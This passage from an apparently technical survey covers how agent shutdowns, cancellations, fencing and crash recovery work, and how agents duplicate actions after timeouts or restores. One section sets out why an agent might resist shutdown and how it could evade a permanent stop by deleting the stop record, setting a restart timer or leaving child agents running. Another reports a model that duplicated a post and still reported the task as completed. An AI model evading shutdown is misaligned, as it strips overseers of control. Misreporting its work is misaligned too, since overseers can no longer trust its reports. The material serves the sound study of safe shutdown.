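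The order of the shutdown steps matters. Suppose a supervisor replaces a dead worker within a second, and each new worker checks for a stop record and gets fresh credentials when it starts.

| Order | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record, withdraw, kill | The supervisor detects the death, reads the record and starts nothing | The work has stopped |
| Kill, withdraw, record | A new worker starts before the operator revokes the old worker's credentials; the record arrives after the new worker's only check | The work continues, although the record marks it as stopped |
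| Withdraw, record, kill | The worker loses access and exits with an error; its replacement collects new credentials before the record exists | The kill ends the replacement, but its credentials are still valid |
| Record, kill, withdraw | Nothing restarts, but surviving children and queued requests can use the old credentials for a while | The work stops, perhaps after some late effects |

In an emergency, an operator may not want to delay the kill even for a second to make the record. Killing first is then reasonable, as long as the operator goes on to complete all three steps, including a second kill for anything that has started in the meantime.

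The program that carries out the stop can also die halfway. If it dies after the first step, writing the record, the worker keeps running, but nothing will replace the worker when it exits. Another operator can find the record and complete the stop, because writing the same record, revoking the same credentials and killing the same process are all safe to repeat.

The record of a stop has to name the task, because a restarted process has a new process number. It must also override any marker that would make the program resume. Joshi describes a harness (the program around a language model that carries out its tool calls and keeps its history) that leaves such a marker on disk so that it can continue after a crash. If the marker is still there after a deliberate stop, the harness resumes the stopped work the next time it starts.

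Designers also have to decide what a supervisor should do when it cannot read the record, for example because the database that holds it is down. If the supervisor starts the work anyway, it may restart work that was deliberately stopped. If it does not, a fault in one database prevents every restart in the system. Leaving the work stopped is safer when it can do serious harm, but starting is usually better for a web server.

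Some agent software already has part of this. Tape, a library for running agents, marks a cancelled run in the run's journal, and by default the agent checks for the mark before each call to a model or tool. A tool that is already running continues until it returns. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose that ending an agent should include cancelling its open tool calls, revoking its tokens, closing its sessions and saving a final record for auditors. A supervisor also needs a record saved when the stop begins.

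Lu's design adds a list of everything each agent has started or delegated, stored where the agents cannot change it. A shutdown controller works through the list, cancelling tasks, disabling schedules and revoking access. A separate verifier then looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. Lu presents this as a design pattern and reports no test of it. If entries are missing from the list, the controller may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of catching everything.

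### A worker that wakes up too late

Sometimes the operator cannot reach the worker because the network has failed or the machine has frozen. If the worker may act only under a lease, the operator can refuse to renew the lease and wait for it to expire.

But an expired lease does not stop a worker that froze just before acting. Kleppmann (2016) illustrates this with two workers that write to the same storage. Each time the lock service grants the lease, it also issues a fencing token, a number higher than any it has issued before. The times in this version are invented.

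| Time | Event | Highest token the storage has received |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Worker 1 gets a 30-second lease and token 33 | 32 |
| 5 seconds | Worker 1 checks that its lease is valid, then freezes just before writing | 32 |
| 30 seconds | The lease expires | 32 |
| 31 seconds | Worker 2 gets the lease and token 34 | 32 |
| 32 seconds | Worker 2 writes with token 34, and the storage accepts | 34 |
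| 60 seconds | Worker 1 wakes and writes with token 33, and the storage rejects it | 34 |

Without the tokens, the storage would accept the write at 60 seconds, and Worker 1 could overwrite Worker 2's data. HBase, one of the databases in the study by Gao and colleagues, once had this fault. Checking the lease again just before writing does not help, because the worker can freeze between the check and the write. Programs in some languages pause to reclaim memory, and Kleppmann notes that such pauses have lasted several minutes. The network can also delay the write, even if the worker never pauses. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

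Each new token must be higher than the last, because a random identifier does not show which holder came later. Kleppmann criticised Redlock, a locking method for Redis, partly because it did not generate increasing tokens. Redlock's designer, antirez, published a rebuttal, but Kleppmann stood by his conclusions. Hazelcast now offers a lock that issues fencing tokens, and the developers of etcd, a store for shared settings, publish two small programs that demonstrate the fault and its fix.

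Stopping work permanently with tokens takes two further measures. In the example, the storage rejects token 33 only because it has already received 34. If Worker 1 had woken at 31.5 seconds, the storage would have accepted its write. In a permanent stop, no second worker will send a higher token, so the operator has to send token 34 to every receiver directly. A restarted worker could also request a new token and receive 35, which the storage would accept, so the lock service has to check the stop record before it issues any token.

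The receiver also has to compare tokens. A company's own database can do this, but an outside email service normally won't, so a message that a frozen worker sends when it resumes will still go out.

### What a cancellation promises

An operator who cannot fence a receiver may still be able to send it a cancellation. Agents often use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. For a long job, an MCP server can return a task number at once, and the client asks for the result later. *Tasks*, the MCP document that defines this process, requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation but not to stop the work. The task may stay marked as "working" after the acknowledgement and may still finish normally. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, so it may be unable to check whether the work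 stopped. The Agentic AI Foundation describes these tasks as part of the protocol's July 2026 specification.

The Model Context Protocol's rules are somewhat stricter for ordinary requests. Servers should stop processing a cancelled request, but may ignore the cancellation if the request cannot be cancelled. Over HTTP, the server must treat a closed connection as a cancellation, so killing the client process, which closes its connections, cancels its ordinary requests. Killing the client leaves a long task running, because the task is meant to outlast the client. The client should store the task number so that it can ask for the result after a crash.

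A2A, a protocol agents use to give each other tasks, offers a similarly weak guarantee. *Airlock* (2026), a paper on containing faults in groups of agents, describes an A2A cancellation as only an attempt. The protocol has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one by one. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its A2A cancel command, says callers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it, so a lack of updates doesn't show that the work has stopped.

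These protocols cannot guarantee more, because a server may have passed the work to a machine it doesn't control, or the effect may already have happened. They could still require a clear answer. Anduril's *CancelTask* describes a task manager in which an agent that has already received a task decides whether the task can be cancelled. If it can't, the agent must report a rejection with the reason, so the operator at least learns that another method is necessary.

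Frameworks for building agents also differ in when a cancellation takes effect. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes an immediate mode and modes that wait for a safe point, such as the end of a model call. If the agent does not reach a safe point in time, the framework cancels it immediately, much as Kubernetes sends SIGKILL after the grace period.

### Effects that arrive after the stop

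*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls of six agent frameworks. The basic tests used no language model. A small program started a tool, cancelled the run while the tool was working, and checked whether the tool's effect appeared after the caller was notified of the cancellation.

In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool produced its effect after the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which Python cannot interrupt from outside. Three of the five cleanly stopped an asynchronous version of the same tool, which regularly returns control to Python. In the JavaScript framework, even asynchronous tools kept running. An operator who presses "cancel" would normally not know which kind of tool is running.

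Khan ran the same test on Temporal, the durable execution framework. A step that sent regular progress signals received the cancellation and stopped. An otherwise identical step that sent none completed its effect after the caller had learned of the cancellation, because Temporal delivers cancellations only in reply to those signals.

Approval requests, which are temporary stops, had a similar gap. In the five frameworks that can ask a person to approve an action, a second action issued at the same time ran while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with four live models on tasks chosen to provoke it. It is probably much rarer in everyday use, because the models mostly made changes one at a time on an independent set of customer-service tasks.

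Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that must approve every outside action. Once an operator cancels a run, SoundGate discards that run's waiting actions and rejects new ones, even from a thread that the framework failed to stop. It blocked every violation Khan had measured, adding about one millisecond to each write. A tool that a programmer forgot to connect to the gate can bypass it, so Khan also had the operating system block all network traffic except to the gate, which makes such a tool fail with an error.

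SoundGate identifies cancelled work by its run, so it would not block a task that a supervisor restarts as a new run. Any gate in front of a receiver also leaves a short gap, because a tool that got approval just before the cancellation may act just after it. Only a check by the receiver, when it accepts the action, closes that gap.

Joshi's rules for stopping an agent require the harness to start no tool and send no request to the model after a stop, so it has to check for a stop before each one. It must also withdraw any open approval request, because a user who clicks "Allow" a moment later would otherwise start the action. It must stop the agent's helpers and tell the model only what is true, because if the model is told that a command was "aborted" when it actually finished, it may run the command again.

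Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, broke the last rule. When a user pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the harness immediately recorded the command as aborted, but in all three trials the command ran to completion and took full effect. When the harness crashed, the command stopped too, again in all three trials.

### When has an authority really ended?

A task may continue even after an operator has cancelled it, revoked its credentials and watched its process exit. In an example from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider before it is shut down. All three shutdown steps succeed, but a worker elsewhere can still use the queued message to turn the reservation into a purchase.

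| Observation | What it establishes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The server acknowledges a cancellation | It has received the request | The work itself, its helpers and messages already sent |
| The process has exited | One process has ended | Remote tasks, timers, queues and credentials |
| The issuer has revoked a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other credentials derived from it, and work already accepted |

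Killing the worker would not always be right either, because the worker may also be doing jobs for someone whose authority is still valid. Zhu and Wang therefore define the goal for one source of authority at a time, such as one user's permission, while the rest of the system may stay busy. That authority is quiescent when it can no longer cause any new effect at a protected receiver and every effect that a receiver accepted shortly before the cutoff has been accounted for.

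Their protocol has four main steps:

1. A central ledger retires the authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of messages already on their way.
2. Each receiver installs a fence, a rule that rejects any further action under the retired authority.
3. Each receiver reports what it accepted before its fence went up, and what has become of every task, timer, credential and reservation that depended on the authority. Work may continue only if another valid authority supports it by itself.
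4. A coordinator matches every message that one system sent with its fate at the other end.

The fourth step is needed because each system can correctly report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them, like the bank transfer in the discussion of snapshots. The coordinator then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete. "Not quiescent" means that the coordinator has found something still active. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, for example because a provider offers no way to install a fence or look up an operation, and the coordinator never changes this verdict to "quiescent" just because time has passed.

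In their main tests, a worker process had already scheduled an effect when the stop began.

| Control | The late effect |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in 2 of 2 runs |
| Authority retired, but no fence at the receiver | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Authority retired and fence installed | Rejected in 2 of 2 |
| The same, after a restart | Rejected in 1 of 1 |
| The same, with a second process that had started from older data | Rejected in 1 of 1 |

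These few runs, all with a local ledger and simulated receivers, show how the mechanism works but not how often late effects occur in practice. With real providers, "indeterminate" could be a common verdict, because MCP and A2A cancellations do not supply the necessary evidence by themselves. The second row matters most for the order of a shutdown because it shows that retiring an authority centrally, like writing a stop record, prevents new work but does not stop an effect that is already scheduled.

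A "quiescent" verdict also doesn't show whether the work was left in a good state. Any half-finished work remains, along with effects that receivers accepted before their fences were in place.

### If killed tasks always resume, why resist?

Some AI researchers worry that an agent with a strong goal would try to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it has stopped. Reliable recovery seems to address this worry, because an agent that cares only about finishing its task loses little by being killed if the task always resumes.

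Let V be the value the agent places on finishing, c the cost of a delay, and q the probability that the task resumes. The expected loss from a kill is

(1 − q)V + qc

If V is 100 and c is 1, the loss is 1 when the task always resumes and 100 when it never does. The argument therefore works for maintenance, reclaimed cloud machines and other interruptions that everybody expects to end. But a kill followed by a guaranteed restart only pauses the work. An operator who wants to end it needs q to be zero, and the agent then has as much reason to resist as it would without a recovery system.

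The agent might not know whether a kill is temporary or final. If 95 of every 100 killed tasks resume, its expected loss is about 6, which may not be worth resisting. This uncertainty offers no protection if the agent can read the stop record or guess from an operator's complaints that the kill is final. The agent could also accept every kill but arrange to be restarted, by deleting the stop record or setting a timer beforehand, so both the record and the means of restarting have to be out of its reach.

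A system may learn to avoid being stopped even when it is certain to resume. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied programs that learn from rewards and that people sometimes interrupt. In their example, a robot earns more by carrying boxes in from outside than by sorting them indoors, but people bring it in when it rains. The robot always gets to continue, yet it may learn to stay indoors because outdoor work often ends early. They showed that some learning methods, such as Q-learning, avoid this bias. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as if the best choices would follow, whereas interruptions affect the estimates of a related method called Sarsa unless its designers modify it.

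*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers shutdowns that are meant to last. It examines ways to adjust an agent's goal so that the agent expects the same value whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button, and finds none that meets all its requirements. One difficulty is that an agent indifferent to its own shutdown has no reason to ensure that the programs it creates also shut down. It could let an operator kill it and leave behind child agents that carry on with the task.

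## What if the killed task is never resumed?

Most of the methods described so far guarantee a correct state only after recovery has run. In the ARIES example, the accounts held 50 too much until then. An operator who keeps the task stopped may also prevent its recovery, which leaves such errors in place.

Never resuming a killed task does little harm to a single database, as long as somebody keeps the disk. Anyone who starts the same software a year later will get the right balances, because the log still contains everything needed for recovery. It does more harm when other people are waiting for something the killed task holds, or are using work it left half done.

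### Waiting for a dead coordinator

Suppose account A, at one bank, holds 500, and account B, at another bank, holds 200. A program called the coordinator moves 100 from A to B using two-phase commit:

1. The coordinator asks both banks to prepare.
2. Each bank locks its account, writes its change to its log and votes yes. After voting yes, it may no longer back out by itself.
3. The coordinator records its decision, which is to commit if both banks voted yes and to abort otherwise.
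4. It sends the decision to both banks, which carry it out and release their locks.

If the coordinator dies before B's bank votes, the bank can roll back its change. If the bank has already received the decision, it can carry it out. After voting yes but before receiving the decision, the bank is in doubt, and according to Teradata, a database company, it cannot take any action of its own. It can't commit, because A's bank may have voted no, and it can't roll back, because the coordinator may already have told A's bank to commit, so it keeps B locked and waits. Restarting the bank's database doesn't help, because recovery finds the yes vote in the log and restores the lock.

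Even if both banks' databases are crash-safe, B stays locked while the coordinator is dead. Oracle's *Manually Committing an In-Doubt Transaction* gives an example in which the locked data is an inventory that other transactions need.

### The operator's forced decision

An operator can end the wait by hand. Oracle's *Managing Distributed Transactions* describes commands that force an in-doubt transaction to commit or roll back. Oracle's *Deciding How to Handle In-Doubt Transactions* advises using them only if the transaction locks data that others need, ties up space in the undo log, or depends on a repair that would take too long.

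The operator at B's bank may choose wrongly:

| What A's bank has done | Operator commits at B's bank | Operator rolls back at B's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Committed: A 400 | B 300: correct | B 200: 100 is missing |
| Rolled back: A 500 | B 300: 100 too much | B 200: correct |

Some databases make this choice automatically, which is called a heuristic decision. Red Hat's *Non-Atomic Transactions and Heuristic Outcomes* says that a participant that decides alone must record its choice, so that the coordinator can compare it with the real outcome after recovering. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Heuristic Commit*, adds that somebody must then compensate for any wrong guess. If the coordinator never recovers, no software reports the error, and the missing 100 may go unnoticed until somebody compares the two banks' records.

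The operator can often avoid guessing by checking with the other bank. If A's bank has committed or rolled back, B's bank should do the same. If A's bank has not voted, the coordinator cannot have decided to commit, so both can roll back. If both have voted yes and neither has received the decision, they can agree on either outcome and the total will still be correct, although the coordinator may have reported a different outcome to the customer before it died. In Oracle's example, one database had committed and only its confirmation was lost, so an administrator who checked that database could safely force the others to commit.

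### Half a cancellation and half a migration

A task that spans several companies can also stop partway through cleanup. Suppose the hotel for trip 52 is full and the customer decides not to go. The agency's program cancels the car, but an operator kills the program for good before it cancels the flight. The customer still has a flight booked, but no car or room. Each company's records are correct, so none has a reason to act.

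If a program has several things to cancel and may be killed partway through and never resumed, it should start with whatever would cost the most if left in place, such as a flight that stops being refundable at midnight.

Databases can end up in a similar condition. Suppose a program moves a million customer records from an old table to a new one, 1,000 at a time, and deletes each batch from the old table in the same transaction. An operator kills it permanently after 400 batches. Recovery has nothing to repair, because every transaction either committed or was rolled back. But 400,000 customers are now missing from the old version of the application and 600,000 from the new one. Resuming the program would finish the job in a few minutes. Otherwise, somebody has to write another program to complete the move or reverse it.

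### One final switch

The migration program could instead fill the new table while leaving the old one intact, then switch the application over in a single transaction, much as Redis replaces its snapshots. If the program were killed and never resumed, the application would still be using a complete table, and anybody could delete the other one, which might be unfinished.

A switch requires a second copy of a million records, and the application has to send customers' changes to both tables during the copying. It also works only within one system, so it cannot cover bookings at three companies.

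### Holds that expire

Temporary holds, which suit bookings at separate companies, still expire after a permanent kill, provided that each company keeps the time itself.

Expiring holds take rooms off sale while they last. If 20 booking programs an hour die while each is holding a room for 30 minutes, dead programs hold an average of

20 × 0.5 = 10 rooms

Five-minute holds would reduce this to fewer than two rooms, but a healthy program that needed six minutes would lose its room. The best hold length depends on how long the slowest normal booking takes and how scarce the rooms are.

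Letting a hold expire is harmful if other work relies on it, as when the agency has already confirmed the flight. A bank that is in doubt cannot safely let its lock expire either, because releasing the account means choosing one of the two outcomes, which is as risky as an operator's guess. Holds that exist to prevent harm, such as a block on a stolen card, should last until somebody deliberately removes them.

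A delay before an action becomes final works similarly. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines and AI systems, suggests that law could require such a delay for some actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Killing the program that ordered a transfer cancels it if the transfer lapses without the program's confirmation, but not if it goes through unless somebody objects. Perez would exempt actions for which waiting is dangerous.

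### Recovery by somebody else

A separate process can handle recovery without restarting the task. In Oracle's databases, a process called RECO settles in-doubt transactions. In an example from Oracle's *In-Doubt Transactions*, a network failure cuts off one database during the commit, and RECO completes the commit there once the network is back, without rerunning the application that started the transaction.

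A travel agency could have a similar cleanup program that reads the log of a dead booking and cancels whatever remains. The log has to be stored where the cleanup program can read it. The cleanup program also needs its own credentials, because an operator who follows the sequence "record, withdraw, kill" revokes the task's credentials before killing it. The stop record has to distinguish the cleanup program from the booking program, so that a supervisor may restart only the cleanup program.

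The cleanup program has permanent permission to act after a stop, which a bug or an attacker could misuse. Letting it cancel bookings but not make them limits the damage, but also what it can repair. If the log contains only "about to book", the program cannot repeat the booking request to get the reference. Either the rental company has to let it look up the booking by its idempotency key, or a person has to call the company.

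### Cutting the power to a machine

Machine designers have long had to decide what state a permanent stop should leave a machine in. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, while a category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. A hard kill resembles category 0, and Kubernetes' grace period resembles category 1, except that the grace period can end before the program has finished.

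Cutting power immediately is not always the fastest or safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade keeps spinning after its motor loses power, but a motor that brakes the blade can stop it sooner. An escalator that stops abruptly can throw its riders. Perez describes escalators in Washington that normally slow to a stop within 60 inches and stop immediately only in an emergency.

Chemical plants need a longer shutdown sequence. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. Automatic controls, relief valves and physical containment protect the plant if the operators fail.

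Plant designers also prepare for the sudden loss of the controls themselves. They commonly design the process to move towards a safe state when power or signal is lost. For example, a continuous signal holds a fuel valve open, and a spring closes it if the signal stops. In 2017, investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant after it accidentally caused the safety controllers to shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram those controllers.

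In the Lac-Mégantic disaster, the loss of power had the opposite effect. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it would stay still only while a running locomotive supplied air to its air brakes. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and shortly before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a stopped train.

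### What the law requires after a stop

Other safety laws also deal with the state a stop leaves behind. When US aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing". They lifted the ban only after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or education. Providers must build these systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure and bring it to a halt "in a safe state", a term the Act does not define. A regulation that Cooley, a law firm, dates to July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from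 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Perez examined 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Thirteen of the 40 are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which has such a requirement. Counting those 13 as one instrument would raise the share with a binding requirement from 18 to 25 percent. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system in operation: the EU AI Act, an older Korean law on information services and Vietnam's AI law. The other four target a service or its use.

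None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. The EU Act specifies who must notify whom about a risk, but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. China's 2026 rules for human-like chat services come closest on preservation, because they require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to keep the relevant records. Without such a rule, a company could comply with a stop order by cutting the power and, as Perez warns, destroy the logs of what the system had done. If a task was left half-finished, those logs may also be the only way to tell what somebody else has to clean up.

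In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular kind of use and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a serious incident. Developers would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating data when the government orders a stop. But Perez notes that the bill sets no sequence for the measures, no time limit on a stop and no conditions for resuming.

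Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and Congress has not passed it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the current session ends. If Congress does not, the bill lapses in early January 2027 and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

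## What do AI agents do when an action may or may not have happened?

An AI agent works in a loop. A program called the harness sends a language model the task and the history so far, and the model writes a tool call, such as a request to pay a supplier. The harness carries out the call, adds the reply to the history and sends everything to the model again, until the model writes that the task is finished. If the harness crashes or the network loses a reply during a call, the action may or may not have happened, as with any other program. But with an agent, the model usually chooses the next step, and it may choose differently each time it runs.

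### A restored agent writes its request afresh

Many harnesses save the history as a checkpoint and continue from the latest one after a crash. An ordinary program can repeat a request by sending the copy it saved, but a restored model composes the request again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of an agent that has to send Bob 500 dollars:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint.
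2. The model makes up a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent crashes. The harness restores the checkpoint, which contains neither the transfer nor the number.
4. The model requests the transfer again, with a new number.
5. The bank finds no earlier transfer with that number and sends Bob another 500 dollars.

The bank's records then show two valid transfers with different numbers, so an auditor has little reason to suspect an error.

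The researchers tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Qwen3-32B. Their simulated bank used the reference numbers to detect duplicates. The agent duplicated the transfer in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The researchers placed each checkpoint just before the transfer, so the result shows that the fault can occur, but not how often it does in practice.

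Any program loses a random key it picked after its last checkpoint, but when a model generates the request, the rest of it can change too. Zheng and colleagues note that rounding differences in GPU calculations can alter a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) adds that a restored agent may work from a later clock time, like the replayed function that missed the promotion.

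Zheng and colleagues also found at least 45 reports of related faults across 12 agent frameworks, including repeated charges and emails sent twice. Most of the reports came from users, and some did not involve a restore. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) measured five frameworks directly. After a SIGKILL, but not after a pause for human approval, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI repeated finished steps even though its documentation said it would not. No two of the five behaved alike, so an agent that resumes safely in one framework may repeat a payment in another.

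Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that would record every irreversible tool call. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record. If a new call had the same purpose as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the old reply without acting again. If the purpose differed, for example because the recipient had changed, it would block the call until the agent explicitly started a new branch of the work. The researchers had not yet built ACRFence, and they note that the model could make mistakes. They also warn that people could deliberately misuse restores.

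A simpler way to recognise a rewritten request is to have the model label each action with an identifier, so that a wrapper program can return the stored result for any repeat. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tested this with a small model, gpt-oss-20b, in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*. It did not detectably reduce harm in 17 test episodes, because the model gave the same action a new identifier when it tried again. They cite another experiment in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

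They also calculated that if the wrapper had compared the contents of the calls instead, it would have caught every harmful call in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched calls that the task required, such as putting a product back into a cart that the agent had emptied.

### Six services and a hidden ledger

An agent that keeps running still has its original request in its history. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well such agents handle ambiguous outcomes in LIMBO, a simulation of six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. A typical task is to charge three customers for an invoice and notify the finance department, with an instruction to do everything exactly once.

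LIMBO records every effect in a ledger that the agent cannot read. A grading program uses the ledger to count duplicates, including any that the agent later refunds or deletes. LIMBO can inject twelve kinds of fault, and it attaches each fault to a particular call, so every model faces the same situation. Li tested nine models from five companies over 25,930 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. The table shows how often the six frontier models, the most capable in the test, duplicated an action.

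| Reply to the agent | What had happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The service had acted, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| Error 500 | The service had acted | 8% |
| Timeout | The request was still in flight and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| Success | The network had delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. Checking works if only the reply is missing. Two weaker models checked less often and duplicated 18 percent of the actions in the first row and 47 percent in the second. The low duplication rates were not a result of agents giving up, since they completed 99 percent of the tasks when the service had not acted at all.

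Checking whether an action happened fails when the action commits after the check. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 published a post on LinkedIn and received a timeout. It listed the recent posts, did not find its own, and published it again. The original post then appeared too, and the agent reported the task as completed. GPT-6 Astra also checked after the same fault, but then asked a human operator instead of posting again. Its rate of late-commit duplicates was the lowest of the six models, at 25 percent, and Grok 4.7's was the highest, at 72 percent.

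Redelivery produces no error, so the agent has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only an idempotency key sent with the first request can prevent one, and in LIMBO's normal version, two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept it. All the frontier models therefore had nearly the same rate of duplicates.

Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the choice of model and how much from the tool contract. When a check could show what had happened, the model accounted for 53 percent and the contract for 30 percent. For late commits and redelivery, the contract accounted for 81 percent and the model for 8 percent. The harness made little difference. Three production harnesses had duplicate rates of 27 to 30 percent, compared with 26 percent for a minimal loop running the same models.

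### Why checking first is not enough

Several researchers have proposed making the harness check whether the action already happened before every retry. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) found in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a wrapper that does this significantly reduced duplicates in all their tests. Li proves that no such method can guarantee exactly one effect if a request may stay in flight indefinitely.

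If a request without an idempotency key times out, the agent can find out what happened only by querying the service.

1. If the service never received the request, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within a time T.
2. Now suppose that the original request is still in flight and will take effect after T.
3. Until then, every query returns the same answer as if the request had been lost. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it sends the request again.
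4. Both requests take effect.

Whatever T is, a long enough delay produces a duplicate. Better reasoning by the model does not help, because the agent lacks the necessary information. It can avoid the duplicate only by leaving some tasks unfinished or by asking somebody who can find out whether the action happened. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also accept that some tasks should stay unresolved, since a query can report the current state accurately while an older request is still in flight (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*).

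An agent can reliably check whether an action happened if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request stays in flight for at most Δ and its effect then becomes visible to queries within λ, an agent that waits Δ + λ before checking will get the right answer.

Li's other proof shows that idempotency keys are sufficient to make a request take effect exactly once. The agent resends the request with the same key until it receives a reply. Every copy carries that key, including any still in flight, so a service that honours keys lets at most one take effect. The agent stops only when it gets a reply, so at least one has taken effect. If a batch, such as a set of database rows, is interrupted, the service must also resume it from where it stopped when the agent repeats the key. The proof assumes that the agent keeps running and the key does not expire.

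### What waiting costs

Li measured the effects of waiting with a program that intercepted each retry, held it for a set time and then checked whether the original request had taken effect. Late requests all took effect after 90 seconds in one version of the test, and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in the other. The table gives the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once, and the average simulated length of an episode.

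| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delays of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39%, 2.9 minutes | 34%, 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Keys accepted on every write | 91%, 0.9 minutes | 92%, 0.9 minutes |

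Waiting two minutes was more reliable than using idempotency keys when the delay was short and known. When delays were unpredictable, even waiting an hour was less reliable than using keys and took more than 50 times as long. In 18 percent of those cases, the request was still in flight when the hour ended.

Agents that waited did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a request that took effect late caused a duplicate. Almost all of them were using a service whose listings or search results lagged by a documented time. They waited that long after the error, but the request had not yet taken effect when they started waiting.

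When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, the agents attached one in 98 percent of episodes without help from the harness. The overall duplicate rate for the four models in this test fell from 28 to 4 percent. Under late commits, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from 68 percent of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from two retries in which the agent had changed the key.

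These agents reused keys far more reliably than the small model in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, but they could see the original key. An agent restored from an earlier checkpoint, like the one that paid Bob twice, no longer has that key.

### When a query gives false confidence

A read-back is a query that shows whether an earlier write took effect. In LIMBO, the frontier models caused the fewest duplicates when they had no read-back, even though having one should make agents safer.

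| Read-back | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Available and up to date | 28% |
| Available but delayed | 31% |

When the agents could not query the service to check whether an action had happened (a read-back), they asked the human operator in 87 percent of episodes, and the operator could find out. When a read-back was available, they usually used it and acted on the answer, even though it could not show a request still in flight. This comparison depends on one social media platform with no read-back and a simulated operator who always answered truthfully within 15 minutes. A slower or less well-informed operator would reduce the advantage of asking.

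A harness can create the same false confidence. Li tested a guard that attached idempotency keys where possible and included a notice that it would check before any identical retry. When commits were late, the guard reduced the share of episodes in which GPT-6 Sol asked the operator from 12 to 3 percent, and the model's duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent. Automatic retries were worse. When a client library repeated failed requests without informing the model, the share of episodes in which each effect occurred exactly once fell from 72 to 50 percent.

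Agents behave differently if a query can report that a request is pending. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) examined 1,296 simulated episodes that began with a pending request. In just six of them, the agent proposed the write again even though its latest query had reported the request as pending.

### Testing both possibilities with one timeout

*Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) uses pairs of cases built from 81 software engineering templates. The agent receives the same timeout in both cases, but in one the action took effect and the reply was lost, while in the other the request was lost. Including both keeps the test from rewarding an agent that always retries or never does. According to Li, the five models in the study retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key.

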